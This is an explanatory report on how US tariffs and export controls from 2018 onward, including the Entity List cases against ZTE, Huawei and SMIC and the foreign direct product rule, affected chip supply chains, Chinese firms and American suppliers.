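The increase in cost here is 0.06 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.015, or 1.5 per cent. An AI server might cost $300,000 and contain $6,000 of similar Chinese parts. The same 25 per cent tariff would add only 0.5 per cent to its cost, because most of the money goes on processors and memory made in Taiwan and South Korea. The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 therefore had little effect on the cost of compute.

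But the tariffs gave the company a reason to move. If it assembled the server in Mexico, it would owe no American duty on the Chinese parts. As long as assembly turned the parts into a new product, American customs officers would treat the server as Mexican, and in 2019 it would have entered duty-free. Taiwanese manufacturers, which build most of the world's servers for other companies, did move assembly for American customers out of China, largely to Taiwan and Mexico.

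Official estimates for the whole industry are also small. The US International Trade Commission estimated that by 2021 the tariffs had raised the price of American-made computer equipment by 0.6 per cent and the value of its production by 1.2 per cent. The figures for furniture were 3.7 and 7.5 per cent. Both estimates appear in the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *Four-Year Review of Actions Taken in the Section 301 Investigation* (2024).

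### Where production went

China's share of American imports fell from 21.6 per cent in 2017 to 13.7 per cent in 2023. Laura Alfaro and Davin Chor tracked the change up to 2022 in *Global Supply Chains* (2023). Vietnam's share rose the most, by nearly two percentage points, and Mexico's also rose. A five-point fall in China's share of a product's imports was associated with a 9.8 per cent rise in the unit price of imports from Vietnam and a 3.2 per cent rise for those from Mexico.

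US records overstated the fall in imports from China. Tariffs gave importers a reason to understate the value of Chinese goods, and the Federal Reserve economists Hunter Clark and Anna Wong found a much larger drop in US records of this trade than in Chinese records.

Chinese parts also kept reaching the United States inside other countries' products. Customs statistics assign the full value of an import to the country of origin, so a router assembled in Vietnam around a Chinese circuit board counts as entirely Vietnamese. Alfaro and Chor found that Vietnam and Mexico imported more from China and received more Chinese investment while selling more to the United States, but they did not calculate how much Chinese content those exports contained.

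Ebehi Iyoha, Edmund Malesky and colleagues used Vietnamese data to measure rerouting, in which Chinese goods pass through Vietnam to the United States with little or no further work. They first counted any product that Vietnam imported from China and exported to the United States in the same quarter. By this measure, rerouting could account for about 16 per cent of Vietnam's exports to the United States in 2021. When they counted only products that the same firm had both imported and exported, the share fell to about 2 per cent. Rerouting was therefore probably rare, and most of the new trade involved real work in Vietnam, often on Chinese inputs. American buyers had reduced their dependence on Chinese assembly much more than their dependence on Chinese components.

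### Japan restricts chip chemicals to South Korea

Japan and South Korea, both American allies, had their own trade dispute over technology in 2019. In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans whom it had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan insisted that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. On 4 July 2019 it began to require a separate licence, with a review of up to 90 days, for each contract to export any of three chemicals to South Korea. Exporters had previously used general licences that covered many shipments. Japan cited weaknesses in South Korea's export controls and denied any link to the court case, but few South Koreans believed this.

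The chemicals were photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which chipmakers use to etch and clean wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (which goes into flexible screens). In the first five months of 2019, Japan had supplied about 92 per cent of South Korea's photoresist imports, about 44 per cent of its hydrogen fluoride imports and about 94 per cent of its fluorinated polyimide imports.

South Korea announced a research programme of 7.8 trillion won (about $6.5 billion) for materials, parts and equipment. Korean consumers boycotted Japanese goods, which almost stopped imports of Japanese beer. Samsung and SK hynix ran down their stocks and tested substitutes. They had had little reason to try these before, because qualifying a new chemical takes months and a bad batch can ruin wafers worth millions of dollars. The Korean company Soulbrain expanded its production of high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride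 within about half a year, and SK Materials began mass production of hydrogen fluoride gas in 2020.

Imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell by about four-fifths between 2018 and 2021. They didn't recover even as Japan granted more licences, because customers had learned to manage without Japanese producers.

Photoresist was much harder to replace. Samsung bought some of the EUV grade from Belgium, but the supplier there was a joint venture of the Japanese company JSR. The American company DuPont agreed to build a plant in South Korea, but Japan still supplied roughly four-fifths of South Korea's imported photoresist in 2021. Samsung began using a Korean EUV photoresist around 2022.

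This is good evidence that a restriction can push the target to replace a supplier, but South Korea was well placed to do so. Korean firms already knew how to make hydrogen fluoride and mainly needed to make it purer. They could also turn to American and European companies, whereas China has faced controls that several governments coordinate. And Japan never cut off supply. It approved the first photoresist shipment in August 2019, and Korean chipmakers did not have to halt production. The two governments settled the dispute in March 2023, when Japan lifted the special licensing rules and South Korea withdrew its complaint at the WTO.

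### When trade carries ideas

The price studies measure what happens when buyers pay more for the same goods. They leave out what a company learns from the goods it buys, for instance when engineers study an imported machine and build a better one. Góes and Bekkers (2023), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, built a model of the world economy that includes this effect. Each year, the productivity of an industry grows by an amount that depends on where it buys its inputs. Without the weights for different industries, the rule is:

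new ideas ∝ sum over supplier countries of (share of inputs)^(1−β) × (supplier's productivity)^β

The parameter β sets how strongly ideas spread from productive suppliers, and Góes and Bekkers set it at 0.44.

Suppose a poor country has productivity 1, a rich one has productivity 4, and each buys 80 per cent of its inputs at home and 20 per cent from the other. The poor country's flow of ideas is 0.8^0.56 × 1 + 0.2^0.56 × 4^0.44, or about 1.63. If trade stops, it buys everything at home and the flow drops to 1, a loss of 39 per cent. The rich country's flow drops from 2.03 to 1.84, a loss of 9 per cent. These losses build up because lower productivity this year means fewer ideas next year. A standard trade model holds technology fixed, so it would include only the effect of higher prices.

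Góes and Bekkers then divided the world into a Western and an Eastern bloc according to how countries vote at the United Nations, and raised trade costs in their model until trade between the blocs nearly disappeared. Up to 2040, real income would be 1 to 8 per cent lower than otherwise in Western regions and 8 to 12 per cent lower in Eastern ones. India, which they placed in the Eastern bloc, would lose 1 to 2 per cent if the model leaves out the spread of ideas and 7 to 10 per cent if it includes it, depending on whether the barriers are tariffs or a near-total break.

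Separating only the electronics industries cost far less, between 0.4 and 1.9 per cent of income. But productivity in China's electronics industry fell by about as much as it did when all trade stopped. If this is right, a government that wants to slow a rival's electronics industry gains almost nothing by taxing imports of its furniture and clothes.

The size of the losses depends heavily on β. With no spread of ideas, the model produces average growth across its regions of 2.2 per cent a year from 2004 to 2019, against an actual 3.6 per cent. Góes and Bekkers chose the β that best reproduced actual growth. They accounted for investment and the size of the workforce, but their β still includes the effects of other things that help poor countries catch up, such as better schools. Ideas in the model travel only with goods, not through scientific papers or people who change jobs. Because the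 productivity figures start from 2014, Western firms in the model have little to learn from China, which is much less plausible now.

A bigger problem for predicting technological competition is that the model does not allow a country that loses access to foreign inputs to respond as South Korea did, by spending more on its own research. It therefore rules out by assumption the possibility that a restriction spurs innovation in the target country.

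### Tariffs and the contest over technology

In 2024 the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative concluded that the tariffs had persuaded China to take some steps, such as legal changes against forced technology transfer and an end to joint-venture requirements in certain sectors. But it also found that China had kept many of the old practices and had become more aggressive in stealing technology online. The office was reviewing a policy it wanted to continue, so it had little reason to exaggerate this failure and more reason to credit the tariffs with the legal changes, some of which China might have made anyway to attract foreign investors.

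The tariffs did not deny China any technology. A Chinese company that sold fewer routers to Americans could still buy American chips, design software and machines, unless the Commerce Department stopped it by other means, as it did with the telecoms company Huawei in May 2019. Patent data also suggest that the tariffs had little effect on the exchange of knowledge. By September 2019 the tariffs covered about two-thirds of American imports from China, but Yang and colleagues found that cross-border patenting declined only in certain fields, especially those that rely heavily on basic science. A tax on most goods should have had a broader effect, so narrower measures probably caused much of the decline.

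Both governments later raised tariffs much further. The average American rate on Chinese goods reached 164 per cent in April 2025 and the Chinese rate on American goods 146 per cent, before both sides lowered their tariffs. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, but other tariffs remained or replaced them, and in July 2026 the average American rate was about 36.5 per cent and the Chinese rate about 31 per cent. Trade between the two countries had fallen by more than a quarter by the end of 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Washington still hesitated to tax compute, and Trump exempted most imports from the 25 per cent tariff he imposed on advanced chips in January 2026.

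China sells the United States more than four times as much as it buys from it, so it cannot win a trade war using tariffs alone. In April 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, most of which it refines. These metals are used in magnets, electronics and weapons. That autumn the two governments agreed to suspend some of their tariffs and export controls for a year.

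## 2018 to 2020: how export controls reached ZTE, Huawei and SMIC

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. Between 2018 and 2020, BIS restricted several Chinese technology companies for various stated reasons and rewrote its rules to cover chips that a Taiwanese factory made for a Chinese customer.

### The rules in 2018

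Whether an exporter needed a licence depended on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS published a list of sensitive items, such as precise machine tools and very fast chips, and the countries for which each one needed a licence. Most ordinary goods were not on the list, and exporters could send them almost anywhere without a licence.

The law firm Covington's *Commerce Department Adds Huawei and 68 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2019) explains that suppliers need a licence to send even ordinary commodity products to recipients named on the Entity List. For most listed companies BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which means officials refuse the licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it.

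A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which organisations go on the Entity List. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or might do so. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018), a majority of the committee can add an organisation, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

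American goods remain under these rules anywhere in the world. Foreign goods came under them in two ways. First, selling a product to China could require an American licence if controlled American parts made up more than 25 per cent of its value. A Taiwanese company selling a $1,000 server to a Chinese buyer would need a licence if the server contained $300 of controlled American parts, but not if it contained $200. Only parts that would themselves have needed a licence for China counted as controlled, so a server full of common American chips could contain no controlled parts.

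The second was the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959. It covered foreign goods made directly from sensitive American technology, even if they contained no American parts. But until 2020 it applied only to goods that were themselves sensitive, mostly for military reasons, and phone processors were not. The machines used to make a chip also did not count as part of its content, so a Taiwanese foundry could sell phone processors made on American machines to almost anyone.

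### ZTE, April to July 2018

ZTE, a company in Shenzhen that makes phones and network equipment, had illegally shipped American technology to Iran and North Korea and lied to investigators about it. In March 2017 it accepted penalties of $1.19 billion, of which $300 million was suspended. The Bureau of Industry and Security also imposed a seven-year ban on American exports to ZTE, but suspended the ban on condition that ZTE committed no further violations.

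BIS activated the ban on ZTE in April 2018. ZTE had promised to discipline the employees responsible but had paid them full bonuses, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018). A denial order is harsher than an Entity List entry because suppliers ordinarily cannot apply for a licence. ZTE relied on American chips for its phones and networks, and within a month it told investors in its *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that its "major operating activities" had ceased.

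On 13 May Trump tweeted that he and Xi were working together to get ZTE back into business, and the two sides reached a deal on 7 June. ZTE paid another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow. It also replaced its board and accepted a compliance team answerable to BIS for ten years, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) reported when the ban ended in July. ZTE's revenue for the first half of the year fell 27 per cent from a year earlier, and it made a net loss of 7.8 billion yuan, according to Reuters' *China's ZTE posts 1.1 billion first-half loss* (2018).

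The Commerce Department had described the ZTE ban as unrelated to the trade dispute. But according to the Los Angeles Times (2018), lifting it was one of Beijing's main demands as tensions rose. Trump in effect turned a punishment for breaking sanctions into something he could bargain with. The Senate voted in June to restore the ban, but negotiators dropped the provision from the final defence bill.

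### The two laws of August 2018

The same bill, which Trump signed on 13 August, contained two laws on technology. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gave export controls a permanent legal basis. The previous law had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had kept the rules in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. ECRA exempts export control rules from the usual requirement to publish a draft and invite comments, so BIS can list a company without warning.

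ECRA also required the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and not yet on its lists. Before controlling a technology, officials had to consider whether other countries already had it, whether a control would slow its development in the United States, and whether a control would stop it from spreading. In November 2018 BIS proposed 14 categories to examine, among them AI, with subfields as broad as computer vision and speech recognition.

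Companies and universities objected strongly. Much AI research was already public, and export controls don't cover published information. By the end of 2020 BIS had added only a few narrow controls. The main one on AI, imposed in January 2020 under a different procedure, covered certain software for training neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. Controlling AI as a body of knowledge had proved very hard, which is one reason Washington later concentrated on chips.

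The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) strengthened the committee that screens foreign purchases of American companies. The committee could previously review only deals that gave a foreigner control, such as the bids for Aixtron's American business and Lattice. FIRRMA let it review smaller stakes in companies that handled critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gained a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in important decisions. It also required the parties to some of these deals to notify the committee. Any technology that the government controlled as "emerging" under ECRA automatically counted as critical under FIRRMA, so the slow progress on ECRA also limited FIRRMA.

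Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from about $46 billion in 2016 to about $5 billion in 2018, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. FIRRMA can explain very little of this, because most of the fall came before it passed. China had been restricting its own companies' foreign purchases since late 2016, and American reviewers had already become stricter.

### Fujian Jinhua, October 2018

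Fujian Jinhua was a new company that planned to make DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, with $5.6 billion in state backing. The American memory maker Micron accused it of stealing designs through its Taiwanese partner, UMC. On 30 October 2018 BIS put Jinhua on the Entity List, and two days later the Justice Department announced criminal charges and launched the China Initiative.

The stated reason for the listing was partly commercial. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) argued that Jinhua's output would threaten the "long term economic viability" of American companies that supplied memory for military systems. Lawder (2018) reported that officials were concerned the company would flood the market with cheap chips. Governments can use the argument about military suppliers to justify protecting almost any industry, since most industries sell something to the armed forces.

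Jinhua was close to mass production when it was listed, but it depended on American machines and the engineers who installed them, and those engineers left at once. By early 2019 the company had almost run out of imported materials and was about to stop production, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020. But in February 2024 an American judge acquitted Jinhua, finding that prosecutors had not proved it misappropriated Micron's data, Bloomberg reported. By then the listing had kept Jinhua out of the market for more than five years.

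Jinhua is the clearest case of an export control stopping a Chinese chipmaker, but the control did not stop the Chinese memory industry. CXMT, another state-backed company, was not on the Entity List and kept buying foreign equipment. Nikkei Asia's *China makes inroads in DRAM chips in challenge to Samsung and Micron* reports that by 2024 CXMT had about 10 per cent of the world's DRAM wafer capacity, though its market share was smaller because its chips were of lower quality. Jinhua was making small batches of lower-grade DRAM with Huawei's help.

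### Huawei, May 2019

Huawei was a much bigger target. It was the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment and second-largest maker of smartphones, and its subsidiary HiSilicon designed advanced processors, which TSMC manufactured. American officials feared that China could use Huawei's 5G networks for spying, which Huawei denied. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based the listing of 16 May 2019 on an indictment for evading sanctions on Iran, according to its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019). The listing covered Huawei and 68 affiliates in 26 countries and territories, with a presumption that export licence applications would be denied. BIS added another 46 affiliates in August 2019 and 38 in August 2020, because it expected Huawei to use them to get round the restrictions.

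Some exports continued under a temporary general licence, which let American companies support Huawei's existing networks and phones. One reason for the licence was that rural American carriers used Huawei equipment. The Rural Wireless Association told BIS that up to a quarter of them did. BIS extended the licence repeatedly until August 2020.

New Huawei phones could not carry Google's apps, which badly hurt sales in Europe. Huawei had less trouble getting chips. Within weeks, Micron and Intel resumed some shipments after their lawyers concluded that many products made outside the United States did not need a licence. TSMC reached a similar conclusion about the processors it made for Huawei and continued to supply them.

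### The AI companies, October 2019

In October 2019 BIS listed 28 Chinese organisations for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police or other government bodies, and eight were companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019). The companies included several of China's leading AI firms: SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, known for facial recognition; the speech recognition company iFlytek; and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua.

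The law firm Baker McKenzie believed this was the first time BIS had used the list against companies over human rights violations that did not otherwise involve controlled items. The stated aim was to keep American technology out of a surveillance system, but the listing covered everything the companies did, including products unrelated to Xinjiang.

The blacklisting first hurt the companies' reputations and finances. Megvii had filed that summer to raise at least $500 million by selling shares, according to The Business Standard's *US blacklists 28 Chinese entities over human rights abuse*, but its Hong Kong share offering never took place. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began reviewing a joint project with SenseTime (WorldECR, 2019). Sales held up better, with SenseTime's revenue growing from about 3 billion yuan in 2019 to 4.7 billion in 2021, largely from customers in China.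 An AI software company also needs far fewer American inputs than a memory factory does, and could buy processors through intermediaries or rent them from a cloud provider. Still, these companies might have grown faster without the blacklisting.

### ASML's machine

SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, reportedly ordered an EUV lithography machine from the Dutch company ASML in April 2018, and the Dutch government granted an export licence. Washington wanted to stop the delivery, but the Commerce Department audited the machine and found that American parts made up less than 25 per cent of its value, according to one of Reuters' sources. American law therefore did not cover the sale.

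The Trump administration tried to persuade the Dutch government to block ASML's sale of a chipmaking machine to China. Alper, Sterling and Nellis (2020), in *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, reported that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government and that White House officials showed Prime Minister Mark Rutte a classified intelligence report. ASML's export licence expired in mid-2019 before the company had shipped the machine, and the Dutch government did not renew it. The American ambassador publicly confirmed the pressure in January 2020, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020).

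The restriction on selling ASML's EUV lithography machines to China may have been the most important of the period for AI, though it involved no new rule and no blacklist. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to mainland China. SMIC had to make finer chips with older lithography machines, which need several exposures to print what an EUV machine can print in one. Each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of error, so the factory gets fewer working chips from each wafer.

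### One chip under three rules

Suppose HiSilicon designs a phone processor in Shenzhen with American software. TSMC makes it in Taiwan on a production line that includes American machines, then ships it to Huawei.

In May 2019, whether the processor needed a licence depended on its content. It was made in Taiwan with little or no controlled American content, and it was not sensitive enough to fall under the old foreign direct product rule, so TSMC could deliver it without a licence.

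On 15 May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule for Huawei alone, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020). For a foundry like TSMC, the new rule had three conditions:

licence needed = (factory uses listed American technology) AND (Huawei designed the chip) AND (the chip is going to Huawei)

The HiSilicon processor met all three conditions, so TSMC now needed a licence. BIS let foundries deliver chips already in production until 14 September. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, which had provided about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2019.

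But the second condition left a gap, because it covered only chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei could buy a standard processor from MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer that also uses TSMC, without anyone needing a licence, so it could still make phones without chips of its own design. American chip designers disliked this too, because they needed licences to sell Huawei similar products.

On 17 August 2020 BIS removed the condition about design. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) also widened the last condition:

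licence needed = (factory uses listed American technology) AND (Huawei is a party to the deal, or the chip goes into something Huawei makes, buys or orders)

| Rule | HiSilicon processor made by TSMC | MediaTek processor made by TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| May 2020 | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| August 2020 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

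The wider last condition stopped Huawei from getting round the rule by having another company buy the processor and mount it on a circuit board that Huawei then bought. The rule still applied because the chip would end up in something Huawei had ordered.

A foundry could avoid the August rule only by doing without American technology, which BIS had made nearly impossible. BIS counted a machine as essential if it was used at any stage of production, including inspection and testing, so a single American testing machine could bring a production line's whole output under the rule. The industry asked BIS to exempt older chips, such as those of the 28-nanometre generation, but BIS refused. It agreed to consider licences case by case for products that supported only 4G or older networks, and Qualcomm soon received one for 4G phone chips.

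The rule still had two weaknesses. It applied only if the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that Huawei was involved. In 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made chip in one of Huawei's AI processors; the chip had apparently been ordered through another Chinese company. The rule also covered Chinese foundries that used American machines, but Washington had no inspectors in their factories and no practical way to stop a delivery within China.

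### SMIC, December 2020

SMIC was the obvious foundry for Huawei to turn to. On 18 December 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (BIS, 2020) cited China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian companies share technology with the army, and evidence that SMIC dealt with military suppliers. SMIC denied making anything for military use.

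SMIC's terms were much milder than Huawei's. The presumption of denial covered only items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, and BIS would judge everything else case by case. Commerce officials called the restriction preemptive, because SMIC mostly made older chips and would need American tools to reach 10 nanometres, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020).

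The word "uniquely" weakened the rule considerably. Many of the machines that etch, coat and clean wafers can work on both 28-nanometre and 7-nanometre chips, so they are not uniquely required for the finer ones. EUV machines are uniquely required for finer chips, but the Dutch were already withholding them. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney also warned in *US Govt Sanctions Chinese and Russian Entities* (2021) that SMIC might already own much of the technology for finer chips.

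BIS was also generous with licences. Documents that a congressional committee released in 2021 show that it approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers and $61 billion for Huawei's between November 2020 and April 2021. Actual sales were lower, because a licence sets a maximum and companies often ship less. SMIC's revenue rose from $3.9 billion in 2020 to $7.3 billion in 2022 and about $9.3 billion in 2025. In 2022 TechInsights found that SMIC had made a 7-nanometre chip for bitcoin mining, which was beyond the limit BIS had set.

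### What happened to Huawei

The revenue figures below come from Huawei's annual reports, and the phone figures are mostly estimates by market researchers.

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Phones shipped (million) | Main source of its advanced phone chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | 206 | TSMC |
| 2019 | 859 | 241 | TSMC |
| 2020 | 891 | 189 | TSMC until September, and stockpiles |
| 2021 | 637 | about 35 | Stockpiles, and Qualcomm under licence |
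| 2022 | 642 | about 30 | Stockpiles, and Qualcomm under licence |
| 2024 | 862 | about 47 in China | SMIC |
| 2025 | about 880 | about 47 in China | SMIC |

The 2019 listing had little visible effect on Huawei's revenue, which rose by 19 per cent that year as Chinese customers bought more of its phones and made up for losses abroad. In the second quarter of 2020 Huawei overtook Samsung as the world's largest phone seller, partly because the pandemic hit Samsung's markets harder than China. Revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021, after the United States had applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei.

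Part of that fall came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, in November 2020, after which Honor's phones no longer counted towards Huawei's totals. Huawei sold the brand because it could no longer get chips for it, so this loss was an indirect result of the controls. The company's network equipment business shrank much less, because it needs far fewer chips per yuan of revenue and its chip stocks could last longer.

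In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. Huawei's last processor from TSMC, in 2020, had been a 5-nanometre chip, so SMIC's chip belonged to an older generation. Many commentators nevertheless took the phone as proof that the controls had failed. In late 2025 TechInsights judged that SMIC's newest process for Huawei still fell short of TSMC's 5-nanometre technology.

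By 2025 Huawei's revenue was close to its 2020 peak. The company had moved into car technology, cloud computing and AI processors, and had raised its research spending from about 102 billion yuan in 2018 to about 180 billion in 2024. The controls took away most of its foreign phone business and set it back several years in chips, but they also gave it a strong reason to build up Chinese suppliers, and the company survived. Huawei had unusually large financial resources and the support of the Chinese state, so a smaller company might not have survived the same controls.

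### China's first responses

The ZTE ban alarmed Beijing well before the rules on Huawei did. In May 2018, while ZTE was shut down, Xi told China's leading scientists that the country could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them.

The Chinese government had already set up a national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. In October 2019 it started a second one with 204 billion yuan, or about $29 billion, and put more emphasis on equipment and materials. On 15 May 2020, the day BIS changed the rules on Huawei, SMIC announced that this second fund and a Shanghai fund would invest $2.25 billion in its most advanced factory. In August 2020 the State Council exempted some chipmakers that could make 28-nanometre or finer chips from corporate income tax for up to ten years.

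Much of the money was wasted. Hongxin, a company in Wuhan that planned to spend 128 billion yuan on advanced chipmaking, ran out of money in 2020 without producing a commercial chip. It had attracted local government support although its founders had no record in the industry. The funds began before the American controls, so not all of China's later progress was a reaction to them.

Stockpiling brought quicker results. Huawei's inventories rose from about 97 billion yuan at the end of 2018 to 167 billion a year later. In the four months before the September 2020 deadline, it bought as many processors as TSMC could deliver. The long gap between announcing a restriction and enforcing it gave Huawei time to reduce the damage. China's chip imports rose by about 15 per cent in 2020, to $350 billion, though the pandemic boom in electronics also contributed.

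China's legal response was slower. On 31 May 2019, two weeks after the Huawei listing, the Commerce Ministry announced an "unreliable entity list" for foreign companies that cut off Chinese customers for non-commercial reasons. It published the rules only in September 2020, days after TSMC's last deliveries to Huawei. A company on the list could lose the right to trade with China or invest there, so a foreign supplier that obeyed an American ban could be committing an offence in China. But the ministry listed no companies until February 2023, when it named two American arms manufacturers over sales to Taiwan. China still wanted foreign chip companies to stay, and punishing them for obeying American law would probably have driven some away.

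China's Export Control Law, in force since 1 December 2020, mattered more in the long run. It combined the country's separate rules on military, nuclear and dual-use exports and allowed the government to retaliate against countries that abused export controls. A few months earlier, China had added content-recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies, which let it block a forced sale of TikTok's algorithm to an American buyer.

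In October 2025, China's Commerce Ministry extended its rare-earth controls to goods made abroad. One rule covered goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology, much like the American foreign direct product rule. Another covered goods in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value, whereas the usual American threshold for China is 25 per cent. Beijing suspended both rules a month later as part of its truce with Washington.

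## What export controls did to firms and innovation in China and the United States

An export control can weaken a company by cutting off parts, machines and software that it cannot make itself. The company's research suffers too, because its engineers need imported tools for their experiments and learn from using them. But the control also removes a foreign competitor for domestic suppliers. A Chinese maker of etching machines that could not win orders against an American rival can now sell to customers who can no longer buy from that rival, and use the revenue to improve its machines.

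Economists therefore have two opposite predictions about innovation in the target country, and both have supporters outside economics. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, quote Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, who said in 2024 that "export controls are working" and that Chinese technology was years behind. They also quote René Haas, head of the chip designer Arm, who warned in 2025 that controls force "other ecosystems to grow up".

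Controls might also change very little. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, point out that a company on the Entity List may have stockpiled what it needs, or may buy it illegally through another firm. It may use few American parts, or the Chinese government may make up its losses with subsidies.

Both predictions can be true, but for different companies. A ban on exporting American machines hurts the Chinese firms that used to buy them and helps the Chinese firms that make substitutes. Whether researchers find that controls spur innovation can therefore depend on which firms they study.

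### The cost to American suppliers

American suppliers lost market value as soon as the US government blacklisted one of their Chinese customers. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, combined three American export control lists, including the Entity List, with records of which companies sell to which. They compared suppliers of blacklisted Chinese firms with other American firms of similar size in the same industry. The suppliers' share prices fell 2.5 per cent more than normal market movements would explain. This cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, and the whole group $130 billion. Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect over many years, so the $130 billion is not comparable with the $7.2 billion a year that the 2018 tariffs cost the American economy.

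The American suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were on no list and less likely to take on new Chinese customers, though the law required neither. They probably feared that they could be held liable if an unlisted buyer resold the goods to a banned one. In the three years after a customer was listed, they did not find replacement customers in the United States or in friendly countries. Their revenue, profits and employment fell and banks tightened lending to them, but their investment in buildings and equipment did not drop significantly.

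The blacklisted companies had more success replacing their American suppliers. They formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and suppliers outside the United States that the controls did not cover earned more. When one government imposes a control alone, its own firms can therefore lose part of their market to foreign competitors.

In *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Andreas Schumacher reached a more reassuring conclusion about innovation. He studied the 30 chip companies in a leading American share index, using what their managers had told investors to sort them by whether the controls had affected them. He then compared their research spending in the two years before and after the Huawei listing of May 2019, and did the same for the wider chip controls of October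 2022.

| | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after May 2019 | about +30% | about +30% |
| Patent filings after May 2019 | +21% | +12% |
| Research spending after October 2022 | +68% | +27% |

The 2022 comparison reveals little about the effect of the controls, which covered advanced AI chips and some chipmaking equipment, because demand for AI hardware took off at almost the same time. Schumacher offers this demand as one explanation for his result, along with government subsidies and the large profits of leading chip firms. The affected companies' research budgets might have grown even faster without the controls, and a comparison with companies outside the AI boom cannot rule this out. Schumacher also used the index as it stood in September 2024, so a company that the controls had badly damaged might already have dropped out. The 2019 comparison is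 more useful because it predates the AI boom, though it includes the pandemic surge in electronics sales.

Investors can lose money while research budgets stay healthy, since a very profitable chip designer can lose a customer without cutting research. Losing a whole market is more dangerous because chip companies pay for research largely out of sales. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, estimates how American chipmakers' revenue and research would change if trade in chips with China ended. The controls of 2018 to 2020 came nowhere near ending that trade. BIS approved licences worth tens of billions of dollars for Huawei's and SMIC's suppliers alone.

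Studies of a wider range of companies are less reassuring than Schumacher's. *Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that American suppliers of blacklisted firms innovated less after the blacklisting. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a 2025 conference poster, reports the same result for 160 suppliers. At the World Bank, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, looked at all American firms working in the blacklisted companies' technology fields. They found no significant change on average, but American firms that had previously worked with Chinese inventors filed fewer patents. The harm to American innovation therefore seems concentrated in firms with close Chinese ties, and Schumacher's index of 30 large companies may be a poor guide to it.

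### Blacklisted companies shrank

In China, the clearest finding is that companies on the Entity List became smaller. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 of them with similar Chinese firms that were not on the list, using data from 2012 to 2024. All three researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government.

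| Measure | Average change after listing |
|---|---|
| Intangible assets, such as patents and licences | −61% |
| Revenue | −58% |
| Cash | −51% |
| Total assets | −36% |
| Employees | −33% |
| Profit | no significant change |
| Solvency ratio (ability to cover debts) | no significant change |

Albertson and his co-authors suggest three reasons why a ban on buying parts cut sales so much. A company's products may get worse without American components, customers may avoid a supplier that looks risky, or the company may be unable to fill its orders. Revenue fell fastest in electronics and computing, where firms probably depended most on American inputs.

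The unchanged solvency ratio is weak evidence that blacklisted firms survive. Albertson and his co-authors began with 1,227 Chinese entries on the Entity List, found some financial data for 660 and had enough to study only 149. They included only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing, which excluded any that collapsed within two years. They acknowledge this limitation. They also cannot tell a company that closed from one that stopped publishing its accounts.

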